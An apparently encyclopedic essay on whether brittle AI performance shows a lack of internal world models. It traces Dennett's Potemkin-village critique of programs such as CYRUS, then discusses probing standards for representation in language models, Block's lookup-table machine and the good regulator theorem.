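# Does shallow competence in AI systems show that they lack internal world models?

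## Dennett's charge and the programs it was aimed at

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an internal structure that represents the states of some domain and how they change, and that a system uses to produce its outputs. A chess program that stores the position of every piece and calculates how each move would change it has a world model of chess. Researchers disagree about whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have anything comparable for the subjects they write about. Programmers did not build one into them, and a system that solves a difficult problem may fail on an easier variant of it.

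Many observers take the unevenness as a sign that nothing lies behind the good answers. That suspicion is older than language models. Its best-known statement is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?*, which he reprinted in his collection *Brainchildren* in 1998 and, with a new postscript, in 2004. Dennett compared the AI programs of his day to Potemkin villages, the painted fronts that, according to legend, Grigory Potemkin put up along Catherine the Great's route. A facade, in this sense, is a system that gives good answers only on the inputs likely to be tested and has nothing that would let it handle the rest.

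### The Turing test as a quick probe

Dennett was writing about the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" In the form most people now know, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Turing did not have a tournament in mind, since in one version of his question, collected in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024), he sets aside how the computers then available would do and asks only whether one can imagine a computer that would do well.

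Dennett thought that philosophers had mistaken the purpose of the Turing test. He wrote that Turing meant it as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", in a passage that Oscar Firschein (1986) quoted in *Turing Tests*, a message to an early internet discussion list. On this reading, the test was meant to be so demanding that a pass would end the argument with a sceptic about machine thought. Much later, in *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett likened the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement about whether the ball went through into a plain result.

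A conversation can show that a machine is intelligent only if it reveals more than skill at conversation. Dennett assumed that it does. His "quick-probe assumption" is that nothing could win Turing's game, with no limit on what the judge may ask, unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He supported this with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocate violence. Any reader takes "they" to mean the group. If "advocate" is changed to "fear", "they" means the committee. The grammar is the same, so the reader must be drawing on knowledge of committees, parades and what each side wants. Since a judge may ask about anything, a machine would need such knowledge about practically everything. This is why Dennett complained, in the summary he attached to the 2004 reprint, that people "typically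 mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude".

His analogy was a test that counts a city as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional athletic contest, and eat *quenelles de brochet à la Nantua*, a French dish of pike dumplings, for lunch. These are only signs of greatness, but the test works because a city that has all of them almost certainly has a great deal else, and because a visitor can check them in a day, while a full survey would take months. It stops working once a city sets out to pass it. The chamber of commerce of Great Falls, Montana, could hire some musicians, a basketball team and a cook, rent a cheap Rembrandt, and get the town counted as great.

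So a quick probe is good evidence as long as nobody built the system to satisfy it. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, imagines a machine that engineers design to track rats across a city, in a world where nobody has heard of Turing. If that machine passed his test, the result would be astonishing, and we would learn a lot about the machine. We would learn much less from a pass by a system designed to pass, just as an inspector learns little about a school's general education from pupils who have rehearsed Mozart operas day after day. Dennett's reply for the unrestricted test was that cheating on it is too hard, because a judge who may ask anything leaves the builder no short list of things to prepare for. He had no such reply for restricted tests, which he thought were everywhere.

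### CYRUS and the price of detail

The Potemkin comparison comes in at this point of the essay, and the reason Dennett gave for it is economic. In paraphrase: filling in the details of an AI program is slow and expensive, so its builders fill in the surfaces that somebody is likely to look at or probe, and leave the rest. The product resembles a film set. Nobody need intend a fraud for the visitor to be wrong about it, because a visitor who walks down a normal street and sees fronts is right to assume houses. (The image has lasted. In 2025 researchers took up the word "potemkin" for a particular kind of wrong answer by language models.)

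In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's CYC project set out to enter by hand, in a single formal language, the millions of facts that an encyclopedia states or takes for granted, such as that people generally prefer not to have their feet cut off. Dennett reported in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* that the work was then expected to take person-centuries, which put it beyond the reach of a doctoral student. He also reported that most of the field's opinion setters doubted the project would teach anybody anything about the mind.

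Dennett's main example was CYRUS, a program that Janet Kolodner wrote as a doctoral student in Roger Schank's laboratory at Yale. It was an ambitious version of a standard line of research at the time, described by Bolter (1984), in which programs read news reports and then answered questions about them. Kolodner wanted to model how people organise their memories of events, and she gave the program the memories of Cyrus Vance, President Carter's Secretary of State. Another program condensed the news agency reports that mentioned Vance, and CYRUS filed the results by kind of event. A user then typed questions as if to Vance himself.

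Dennett found the answers impressive. When asked where Vance had stayed on his last visit to Saudi Arabia, CYRUS gave a palace and a date. When asked whether Vance's wife had ever met Mrs Begin, the wife of the Israeli prime minister, it named a state dinner in Israel in January 1980. Kolodner's program could reconstruct that answer without a stored sentence about the two women. Because wives attend state dinners, it could search for one at which both husbands were present. The program handled thousands of such questions.

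Dennett then asked CYRUS whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, because he wanted to know whether the program had any record that Margaret Thatcher and Indira Gandhi were women. It answered neither yes nor no, although it easily handled many similar questions.

In April 1980 Vance resigned over the attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Dennett was visiting the laboratory that spring, and he described the effect on the program as chaos. CYRUS had categories for things secretaries of state regularly do, such as meetings, flights, press conferences and state dinners. It had no category for a resignation, and almost all the news agencies' reports about Vance were now about his.

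Dennett concluded that an observer can hardly extrapolate from a sample of such a program's answers to its total competence, and will nearly always err by overestimating it. CYRUS's failures helped him decide where to look in the program, and its text confirmed that it lacked the knowledge its answers suggested. It had definitions for thousands of words, but each contained about as little as its designers could get away with. A lawyer, for example, was defined as an adult human being with some legal function, and hardly anything more. One unanswered question would not have been enough to establish this lack of knowledge, since a person with a perfectly good memory may also fail to answer a question put in an unexpected way.

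### ELIZA, PARRY and SHRDLU

The other famous conversational programs of the period varied widely in how much knowledge lay behind their replies. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966, had almost none. In its best-known version, it plays a psychotherapist. It looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, applies a template for that keyword, exchanges "my" for "your" and "I" for "you", and prints the result. ELIZA may respond to "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user has been unhappy, though it holds no information about unhappiness. If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock phrase that invites the user to go on. Weizenbaum's choice of role does a lot to hide the program's lack of knowledge, because a therapist can answer anything with a question without looking ignorant.

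PARRY, which the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote in the early 1970s to simulate a patient with paranoia, had more machinery. It kept numerical levels of fear, anger and mistrust, which rose and fell with the user's remarks and changed the reply that the program selected. Colby's group had psychiatrists interview both PARRY and real patients over a teletype, and found that psychiatrists could not reliably tell which was which. The test strongly favoured the program, though. Clinicians expect a paranoid patient to be evasive and to return to fixed complaints, so an irrelevant answer counted in PARRY's favour, and they don't ask patients about unrelated subjects such as chess. In a 1974 letter, Weizenbaum mocked the method by offering a typewriter that never replied as an equally faithful model of a patient who never speaks. Colby himself co-wrote a 1980 paper with "the limitations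 of Turing-like tests" in its title.

SHRDLU does not fit the metaphor well. Winograd wrote it at MIT around 1970 to converse about a simulated table with coloured blocks on it. When told to put one block on another, SHRDLU checked its record of the scene for obstacles, moved any it found, carried out the command and updated the record. Afterwards it could print the reason for each step. It had a world model by the definition given above, because Winograd had written one into it, even though its competence was so narrow that it could not answer questions about anything beyond the table.

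Dennett did not object to programs merely because they were made of tricks. In the essay on philosophers and AI, he recalled a debate at Tufts University in March 1978, in which the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked Schank and Winograd. Chomsky eventually granted that human understanding of conversation might rest on hundreds or thousands of jerry-built gizmos, though he thought that psychology would then be uninteresting. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, replied from the audience that psychology could turn out to be like engineering. Dennett sided with Minsky because he thought that a mind produced by natural selection was probably a gadget with many makeshift fixes. A large set of narrow rules that together produce good answers without one general procedure is now called a "bag of heuristics". On Dennett's view, such a system could genuinely understand,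 and the problem with CYRUS was that its rules covered too little.

### The restricted test of 1991

Six years after the essay, Dennett chaired the committee for a public contest in which human judges tested programs. Hugh Loebner, a businessman, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the full Turing test and $1,500 for the best entry of the year. The committee spent almost two years planning the contest. It saw early that no existing program had any chance of passing the test as Turing defined it, so it restricted the test. Each agent, whether one of the six programs or a hidden person, had a single topic, and the judges had to keep to that topic and converse naturally, without trickery. The committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and screened out people with special expertise in computer science.

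Half of the judges took the winning program for a person. Its topic was whimsical conversation, which excuses a change of subject much as paranoia does. Three judges made the opposite error and took Cynthia Clay, one of the hidden people, for a machine because she knew the plays of Shakespeare, her topic, so thoroughly. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, judged that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. The design does seem to have removed the one thing that makes the quick probe informative, the judge's freedom to ask about things the builder did not prepare for.

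Dennett's charge still looked sound in 2008. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that a range of not very subtle questions exposed every program entered in later contests over a decade. Epstein (2008), in *Parsing the Turing Test*, wrote that by some measures conversational programs had made relatively little progress since ELIZA.

### What changes when a system learns

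In every program discussed so far, a person decided case by case what to fill in. Nobody does that for a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is a word or piece of a word; "unhappiness" might enter the network as "un", "happi" and "ness".

The network is a very long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, that contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It converts each token of a text into a list of numbers and transforms these lists through successive layers of calculation. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, the chatbot picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The intermediate numbers in the calculation are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, whereas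 the activations depend on the input. So if a network keeps track of the chess position that a text describes, that record must be in the activations.

Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The training software runs the network on a stretch of text and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Afterwards, developers usually train the network further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or automatic checks give to its answers.

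Dennett's explanation rested on the work needed to add detail. Adding a fact about lawyers took Kolodner's laboratory some hours of skilled work. Nobody writes an entry for "lawyer" when training a language model, and adding the fact takes almost no work if it is already in the text. A general rule may even take up less of the network than the thousands of separate cases it covers, in which case training would favour the rule. These differences are the main reason to doubt that Dennett's 1985 charge applies to language models.

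But training can also leave a network's competence uneven, because it lowers the average penalty, and common cases dominate an average. Suppose a change in the weights would raise *p* from 0.01 to 0.5 on a certain kind of token, reducing the penalty by about 3.9 each time. If such tokens come up once in a hundred, the average falls by 0.039, but if they come up once in a million, it falls by only 0.0000039, and the pressure to make the change is ten thousand times weaker. A network can therefore end up competent on subjects people often write about and shallow on those they rarely do, even though nobody chose which subjects those would be.

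Benchmarks may have a similar effect. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which developers use to compare systems. Developers keep the data and methods that raise the scores, and benchmark questions sometimes end up in the training text. A high score may then be little evidence of the broader ability the benchmark was meant to test. How much it shows in a given case depends on how different the questions were from anything in the system's training data, which outsiders often cannot find out.

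The unrestricted Turing test no longer settles arguments about whether a machine is intelligent. Dennett thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people believe language models have passed and infer that they show signs of intelligence, others accept that they have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others deny that they have passed. The second group has given up the quick-probe assumption. Their position is respectable, since Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, called it the conventional wisdom among philosophers that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence.

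Language models are also harder to inspect. In 1980, a researcher who suspected that CYRUS had a thin notion of lawyers could print the definition and read it. A language model has billions of unlabeled weights, so when it fails, people argue about what the failure means.

That argument often combines two inferences that need separate support. The first is that a system that gets an easy or unusual question wrong has no world model. SHRDLU is a counterexample when the question lies outside its model's domain. Even inside the domain, the model may be inaccurate or cover only some cases, or the network may contain the model but produce this particular answer by another route. The second inference is that a system that answers well must have a world model. ELIZA's users made that mistake about a program that relied on a few templates, and a network trained on a large part of the world's writing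 has far more to draw on. A person can consistently reject both inferences, because showing that a language model's blunders do not prove the absence of a world model gives no reason to think that it has one.

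## What would count as a world model inside a network

Whether blunders show that a network lacks a world model, or good answers show that it has one, depends on what "world model" means. Some people use the term for any internal record of the situation a text describes. Others reserve it for a structure that the network could also use to work out how the situation might have been different. The two groups can agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether language models have world models.

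### A town of four junctions

A hypothetical town has four junctions at the corners of a square: Church in the northwest, Market in the northeast, Station in the southeast and Bridge in the southwest. Streets run along the four sides of the square, so a driver at any junction has two ways to go. A network reads descriptions of taxi journeys, such as "start at Church, east, south", and has to name the junction where the taxi ends up, in this case Station. At least five different things inside the network could produce good answers.

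The simplest option is a table that lists journeys with their answers. It fails on any journey it doesn't list, and the number of possible journeys doubles with each added move. There are 4 × 2ⁿ journeys of *n* moves, which makes 4,096 for ten moves and over four million for twenty. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, now known as Blockhead, that would imitate intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table.

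A bag of heuristics needs far less storage. One rule might be that a journey ending "east, south" or "south, east" ends at Station, because the taxi must be on both the eastern and southern sides of town. Rules that use the last five moves give the right junction whenever those moves include both east–west and north–south travel, which happens fifteen times in sixteen on long random journeys. A tester could expose the rules by asking about a taxi that starts at Bridge and goes north, east, west, east, west, east. The last five moves put it on the eastern side of town but leave open whether it is at Market or Station. Real taxis seldom drive like this, so a test made up of real journeys could easily miss the problem.

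A network with a state record holds the taxi's current junction in its activations, so it can handle the shuttling taxi. It could keep this record without representing how the streets connect, because the taxi's last east–west move and last north–south move together determine the junction, however long ago they were made. If the taxi hasn't yet moved along one of those axes, its starting point supplies the missing information. A network with only this record would have no way to work out the shortest route from the taxi's current junction to Bridge.

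That question calls for a transition model, which stores where each move leads from each junction. For example, east from Church leads to Market, and south from Market leads to Station. Two moves at each of four junctions make eight entries, which replace the four million lines in the table for twenty-move journeys. The network can also apply these entries to moves that no taxi has made yet, which it must do to plan a route. A transition model meets the earlier definition of a world model as long as the network uses it to produce its answers.

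Suppose the council closes the street between Market and Station. Two of the eight entries become false, the one for driving south from Market and the one for driving north from Station. In a plain list, these entries are independent, so a network that learns that the first is false might keep sending taxis north from Station. A causal model includes the street itself, on which both entries depend, so one change corrects both. It can therefore answer "what if" questions, such as how to get from Station to Market with the street closed (west, north, east).

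Correct answers may not show which of these a network has. In the open town, following the taxi move by move gives the same junction for every journey as looking up its last move in each direction. The two methods give different answers only in unusual conditions. Suppose a taxi told to drive down the closed street stays where it is, and the journey is "start at Church, east, south, west". The taxi reaches Market, waits there, and returns to Church, but the rule about last moves gives Bridge.

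Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue for this reason that behaviour alone is weak evidence about mechanism. They also point out that a system can perform well without the underlying competence, or have the competence and still perform badly. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition attribute a slip of the tongue to limits of memory or attention rather than to a gap in the speaker's grammar, and some errors by language models may deserve the same treatment. But such explanations need evidence of their own, because otherwise anyone could use them to protect a theory from any result.

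### When an internal state counts as a representation

Looking inside the network helps only if researchers have a standard for when a pattern of numbers represents the taxi's position. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and proposes an experiment to test each. The pattern must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they define representation.

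To test for information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property of the world from a network's activations. They run the network on many journeys, train the probe to name the taxi's junction from the activations alone, and test it on new journeys. If the four junctions are equally likely, the uncertainty about the taxi's position is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, before the activations are known. The probe gives each junction a probability, and researchers score it with the same penalty used to train language models, but with a base-2 logarithm so that the penalty is in bits. On average, this penalty cannot be smaller than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. So if the average penalty is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 1.7 bits of information about the junction.

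A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. Millière and Buckner give the example of someone who throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents it.

To test for use, the researcher needs an intervention, which means changing a network's activations and observing how its output changes. Harding proposes removing the information about the property and checking whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows how the later layers of the network read the taxi's position, so the researcher has to make it unreadable to every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. The researcher also has to preserve the other information in the same activations. Harding considers a network that fills in the missing verb in "The man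 with the children ... at us". If erasing the information about singular and plural also garbles the network's analysis of the sentence structure, a wrong verb no longer shows that the network was using singular and plural.

Harding's experiment for error starts from a mistake. Suppose the taxi is at Market, but the network answers "Station" and the probes also read Station. The researcher changes the activations until the probes read Market, and leaves everything else as it was. If the answer improves, the network had a record of the taxi's position, and the record was wrong. Harding's own example is a network that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it classifies "waltzes" as a verb. A mistake that a researcher can repair this way is evidence that the network has a representation, so people who infer from a mistake that it has none may be drawing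 the wrong conclusion.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything on their own. The paper also objects that Harding ties her standards to a particular task. On her account, the same activations could represent the taxi's position when the network names junctions but not when it plans routes, which makes claims about representation less general.

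It is also unclear how a record inside a network can be wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske holds that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing were simply carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. One answer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) attributes to Mollo and Millière, is that training gives internal states functions because it selects them for their effects. If training kept a state because it helped by indicating Market, then indicating Market is the state's function, and the state is wrong when it occurs while the taxi is somewhere else.

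### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than Harding does, because they want to know when a language model has something like a belief. They look for an internal mark that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Their four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a network can meet each to varying degrees.

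To be accurate, the mark must be mostly right about things the model ought to know. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where truth tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to detect truth using sentences without negations. Herrmann and Levinstein had already found that such probes learned to detect something other than truth. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France".

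Coherence means that the mark takes consistent values across related statements. "Market is north of Station" and "Station is south of Market" should get the same value, and "Market is not north of Station" should get the opposite one. Experimenters can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer will be sure that it is one or the other. Coherence alone is not enough to identify belief, because a mark for "most Westerners believe this" could be about as coherent as a mark for truth.

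Uniformity requires the same mark to work for every subject, so that researchers who find it in statements about cities can also read it in statements about numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this. The pattern separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were phrased negatively. Herrmann and Levinstein call this evidence weak and expect better methods to reveal more uniformity. They also allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single internal representation of truth.

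The standard of use again requires an intervention, but the right outcome is harder to specify than it is for grammar. If a researcher changes a network's record of "people" from plural to singular, the network should continue with "is" instead of "are". It is less clear what the network should do if the researcher changes its mark on "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false. An honest adviser who lost that belief would stop recommending umbrellas, but a liar might start recommending them.

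Coherence and uniformity seem especially useful for telling a general structure from a bag of heuristics. A network might represent the taxi's position in one form for journeys that start at Church and in a different form for journeys that start at Bridge. It could then pass Harding's tests on each set of journeys without having one record of position that works for all of them.

### Several mechanisms in one network

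Sceptics often object that a language model cannot have a world model because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured whatever spread human genes, and people came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Millière and Buckner call a similar mistake the "re-description fallacy". It is accurate to describe a model as doing next-token prediction or matrix multiplication, but that description leaves open which mechanism produces the right tokens.

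Beckmann and Queloz go further, arguing that some mechanisms researchers have found amount to a kind of understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers. In one, conceptual understanding, a network connects different descriptions of the same thing, so that "Market", "the northeast junction" and "where the fruit stalls are" all produce the same internal state. Their main example is a pattern of activity that researchers found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures, and is strongest when the bridge is present. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

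State-of-the-world understanding connects things with facts about them. It may be static, as in knowing that Market is north of Station, or dynamic, as when a small network trained on the board game Othello updates a record of the board after each move. In principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz's top tier, a compact procedure replaces a list of facts. For the town, this might be the rule that moving east or west changes the taxi's column and moving north or south changes its row. Principled understanding is not the same as a causal model, because a network could have a fully general rule for the taxi's position without having anything that covers a closed street.

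Their claim about how these mechanisms coexist bears more directly on the charge of facades. They argue that a single language model may recite memorised passages, apply crude statistics of word sequences, follow heuristics and run general procedures, so it is better to ask which mechanism performs a given task than to place the whole model at one level. Even the Othello network seems to rely less on its record of the board in the last moves of a game, and the researchers who noticed this suggested that simpler rules become more efficient at that stage. If they are right, the network has a world model but produces some answers in another way.

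Yildirim and Paul (2024), in *From Task Structures to World Models*, also expect a trade-off. They grant that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform certain tasks, and ask how much this includes of people's "worldly" knowledge, which rests on structured models of how things are. They suggest that the answer depends on what the tasks demand and what resources a world model would take up. A network that answers only questions about ordinary taxi journeys has little use for a street map, but one that must find detours needs something like it.

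### Dennett's later view and the charge of facades

All these standards require examining the inside of the network. Dennett's own theory of belief does not. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, divides theories of belief into deep and shallow ones. On deep theories, beliefs are internal states that represent the world and cause behaviour. On shallow theories, a belief is a disposition to respond appropriately across a wide range of situations, whatever internal machinery produces the responses.

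Dennett held a shallow theory of belief. We take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we assume that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act rationally on them. Chess players do this when they predict a computer's moves by assuming that it wants their bishop. Dennett thought that a system really has those beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour reliably in a wide range of situations and no simpler method would do as well.

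He thought such beliefs were more than convenient fictions. In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, he argued that a pattern is really present in data if it allows a description shorter than a complete listing, even if the description gets some details wrong. "It knows its way around town" could therefore describe a real pattern in a network's answers, because the phrase replaces a list of millions of journeys.

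Dennett later called a related idea "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that evolution and computing both show how highly competent systems can arise from parts that understand nothing. Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan, and a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. He thought that comprehension is itself made of such competences and comes in degrees.

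These views may seem inconsistent with complaining about Potemkin villages. Dennett complained that something was missing behind CYRUS's answers, but a shallow theory sets no conditions on what is behind a system's answers, so a perfect facade would apparently meet its conditions.

Dennett can reply that a facade's pattern always breaks down under wider questioning, as CYRUS's did when he asked it about female heads of state. His theory also rules out ascribing richer beliefs than the behaviour supports. As Frankish explains, Dennett would not say that a thermostat believes the room is too hot, since it cannot tell rooms or heat from anything else. He would say at most that it believes something is too something. CYRUS had a one-line definition of a lawyer, so it should be credited with similarly thin beliefs about lawyers. On this reading, Dennett treated the program's text as evidence of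 where its competence would run out.

This reply makes his two positions consistent, but it also makes the charge depend on which questions count. For the network whose rules use the last five moves, the rules are enough to locate the taxi in fifteen in sixteen long random journeys, and a guess between two junctions gets half of the others right. Someone who assumes that the network knows where the taxi is will therefore predict about 97% of its answers. For journeys that end with five moves along the same street, that assumption does no better than a coin toss. Dennett could treat the errors as noise around a real pattern if they were scattered at random at the same overall rate, but they all come from this one type of journey, which shows that the pattern doesn't hold there.

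Dennett's theory also does not justify inferring a world model from competence, or the lack of one from brittleness. On his theory, a system with wide and reliable competence would have beliefs whatever was inside it, so we could not tell from its competence whether it contained a state record, a transition model or something else. Brittle competence would limit the beliefs we could ascribe to a system, but we still would not know what produced its correct answers.

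Frankish applied the intentional stance to a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. When he asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then tested the same fact indirectly, asking whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, was married. All the answers were consistent, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without crediting the model with a belief about where the wedding took place. In another trial, however, the model answered Paris, and he acknowledges that language models sometimes give answers too incoherent for the method to work.

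Frankish concludes that language models have many beliefs but only one desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game by giving replies that are cooperative by human standards. He says Dennett approved of this argument. The Balzac example comes from Dennett, who had met the sentence in Chekhov's *Three Sisters*. Dennett would have bet on its truth in a quiz, but he called this an "opinion", an attitude to a sentence that a person can hold with little understanding of its meaning.

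Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach in *Large Language Models*, drawing on Dennett and the philosopher Richard Rorty. They regard understanding as something people attribute to each other because it helps them predict behaviour, and ask when it would be reasonable to attribute it to a language model. They recommend repeating and rewording test items rather than relying on a single answer. They add that a model may have what a task requires and still fail if the test is badly suited to bringing it out.

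Frankish also considers whether ChatGPT might have beliefs only about sentences. It might believe that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a suitable thing to say, but believe nothing about Balzac. He suspects that the two descriptions would predict the same answers. If so, a shallow theory treats them as two ways of saying the same thing. This is a serious limitation for anyone asking about world models, because they want to know whether the network represents a town or only how people write about it. To find out, they will need evidence about what the network's internal states track and how the network uses them.

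## What argument and theorem can show

Ned Block devised Blockhead, an imaginary lookup table that can hold a conversation, to show that no conversation, however good, proves a machine intelligent. His argument needs no experiment because it requires only that such a machine could exist in principle. The same argument shows that good conversation does not prove a machine has a world model.

### Block's machine

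Suppose a Turing test lasts an hour. Typing takes time and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so a judge can type only finitely many different things. Block's programmers write down every possible opening remark and think of one sensible reply to each. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and carry on until they have filled the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they imitate one person. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later version of the argument, that person is Block's Aunt Bubbles, who replies "Ask my nephew, he's the professor" when asked to explain general relativity.

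During the test, the machine finds the judge's remark in its list and prints the stored reply. It does as well as Aunt Bubbles would, but Block credits it with only the intelligence of a jukebox, because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. It also has no world model, and could answer questions about taxis in the town of four junctions without storing where any street leads.

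Block accepted that nobody could build this machine, but his target was a definition of intelligence. If being intelligent simply meant being able to pass the test, an unintelligent machine that passes would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics. So a coherent description of such a machine is enough to refute the definition. We learn much less from it about whether an actual chatbot that converses well might just be playing back stored replies.

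### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible exchanges of 100 words. The observable universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ or so atoms. Most of the exchanges are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ exchanges.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, worked out the size for an hour's test. He limited the judge to 500 characters a turn, made up mostly of common words, and still counted roughly 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, the Planck length being far smaller than any particle. For the whole conversation, of about fifty exchanges, he put the table at some 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. (Fifty full rounds would in fact give more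 than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, but nothing depends on the difference.)

A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹² bits. Even at one bit per reply, it could store replies to only a tiny fraction of the things a judge might type. So if it does well across that whole range, it must be computing most of its replies rather than retrieving them. But a judge who asks what people usually ask will test only a very small part of the range, and a builder could have stored replies for that part in advance.

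The size argument also does not rule out methods that take up less room than the table. Block thought that technical ingenuity might make it physically possible to build a hybrid with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott objected that nobody had produced the tricks. In his example, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and warns that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate set of branches for every name the judge might have given. A program with one storage slot for the name needs only one set, but it is no longer a table.

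That slot is a state record, although of only one fact, and it shows how the need to save space can lead a system to develop internal structure. But the rules about a taxi's last five moves also save space, without recording where the taxi is. McDermott believed that shrinking the table to a practical size would require serious research on how to represent knowledge. Developers of language models leave the shrinking to training, and we cannot infer from the size argument whether training produced general procedures or an enormous number of narrow rules.

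McDermott also doubted that the table would be mindless. He imagined a program that models a person accurately and keeps her beliefs, such as her husband's name, in a database. Programmers often speed up a program by working out in advance what it will do with a given input. If they did this for every input that could arrive within the hour, they would turn the program into Block's table without changing its replies. McDermott saw no step at which the program would stop being intelligent, so he concluded that we cannot simply assume the table is unintelligent.

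This procedure removes the world model, whatever we think about the table's intelligence. McDermott notes that the store of facts becomes unnecessary once the branches contain every effect it could have on a reply. The original program and the finished table behave identically for the whole hour, but only the original uses an internal record of the world. A behavioural test therefore cannot establish that a system has a world model without a further assumption, such as one about how much the system can store.

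### The good regulator theorem

Several theorems are supposed to show that a system must have an internal model to succeed at a task. The oldest comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps another system under control, as a thermostat does with a room.

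In Conant and Ashby's setting, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome *Z*. Optimal regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that they minimise its entropy, *H(Z)* = −Σ *p(z)* log *p(z)*. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), they proved that any regulator that is maximally simple among the optimal ones must be a "homomorphic image" of the system. This means that the regulator always gives the same response to the same state, though different states may share a response.

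Conant and Ashby's theorem shows much less than its title suggests. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem does not cover every good regulator, because Conant and Ashby set aside those they considered unnecessarily complex. The theorem also uses the word "model" so loosely that a regulator that gives the same response in every state counts as one. Suppose a storeroom is cut so deep into rock that it stays at 12 °C as long as nobody runs the heater. The best regulator for keeping it at that temperature is a heater that is always off, and by the theorem's standard this heater is a model of the weather outside.

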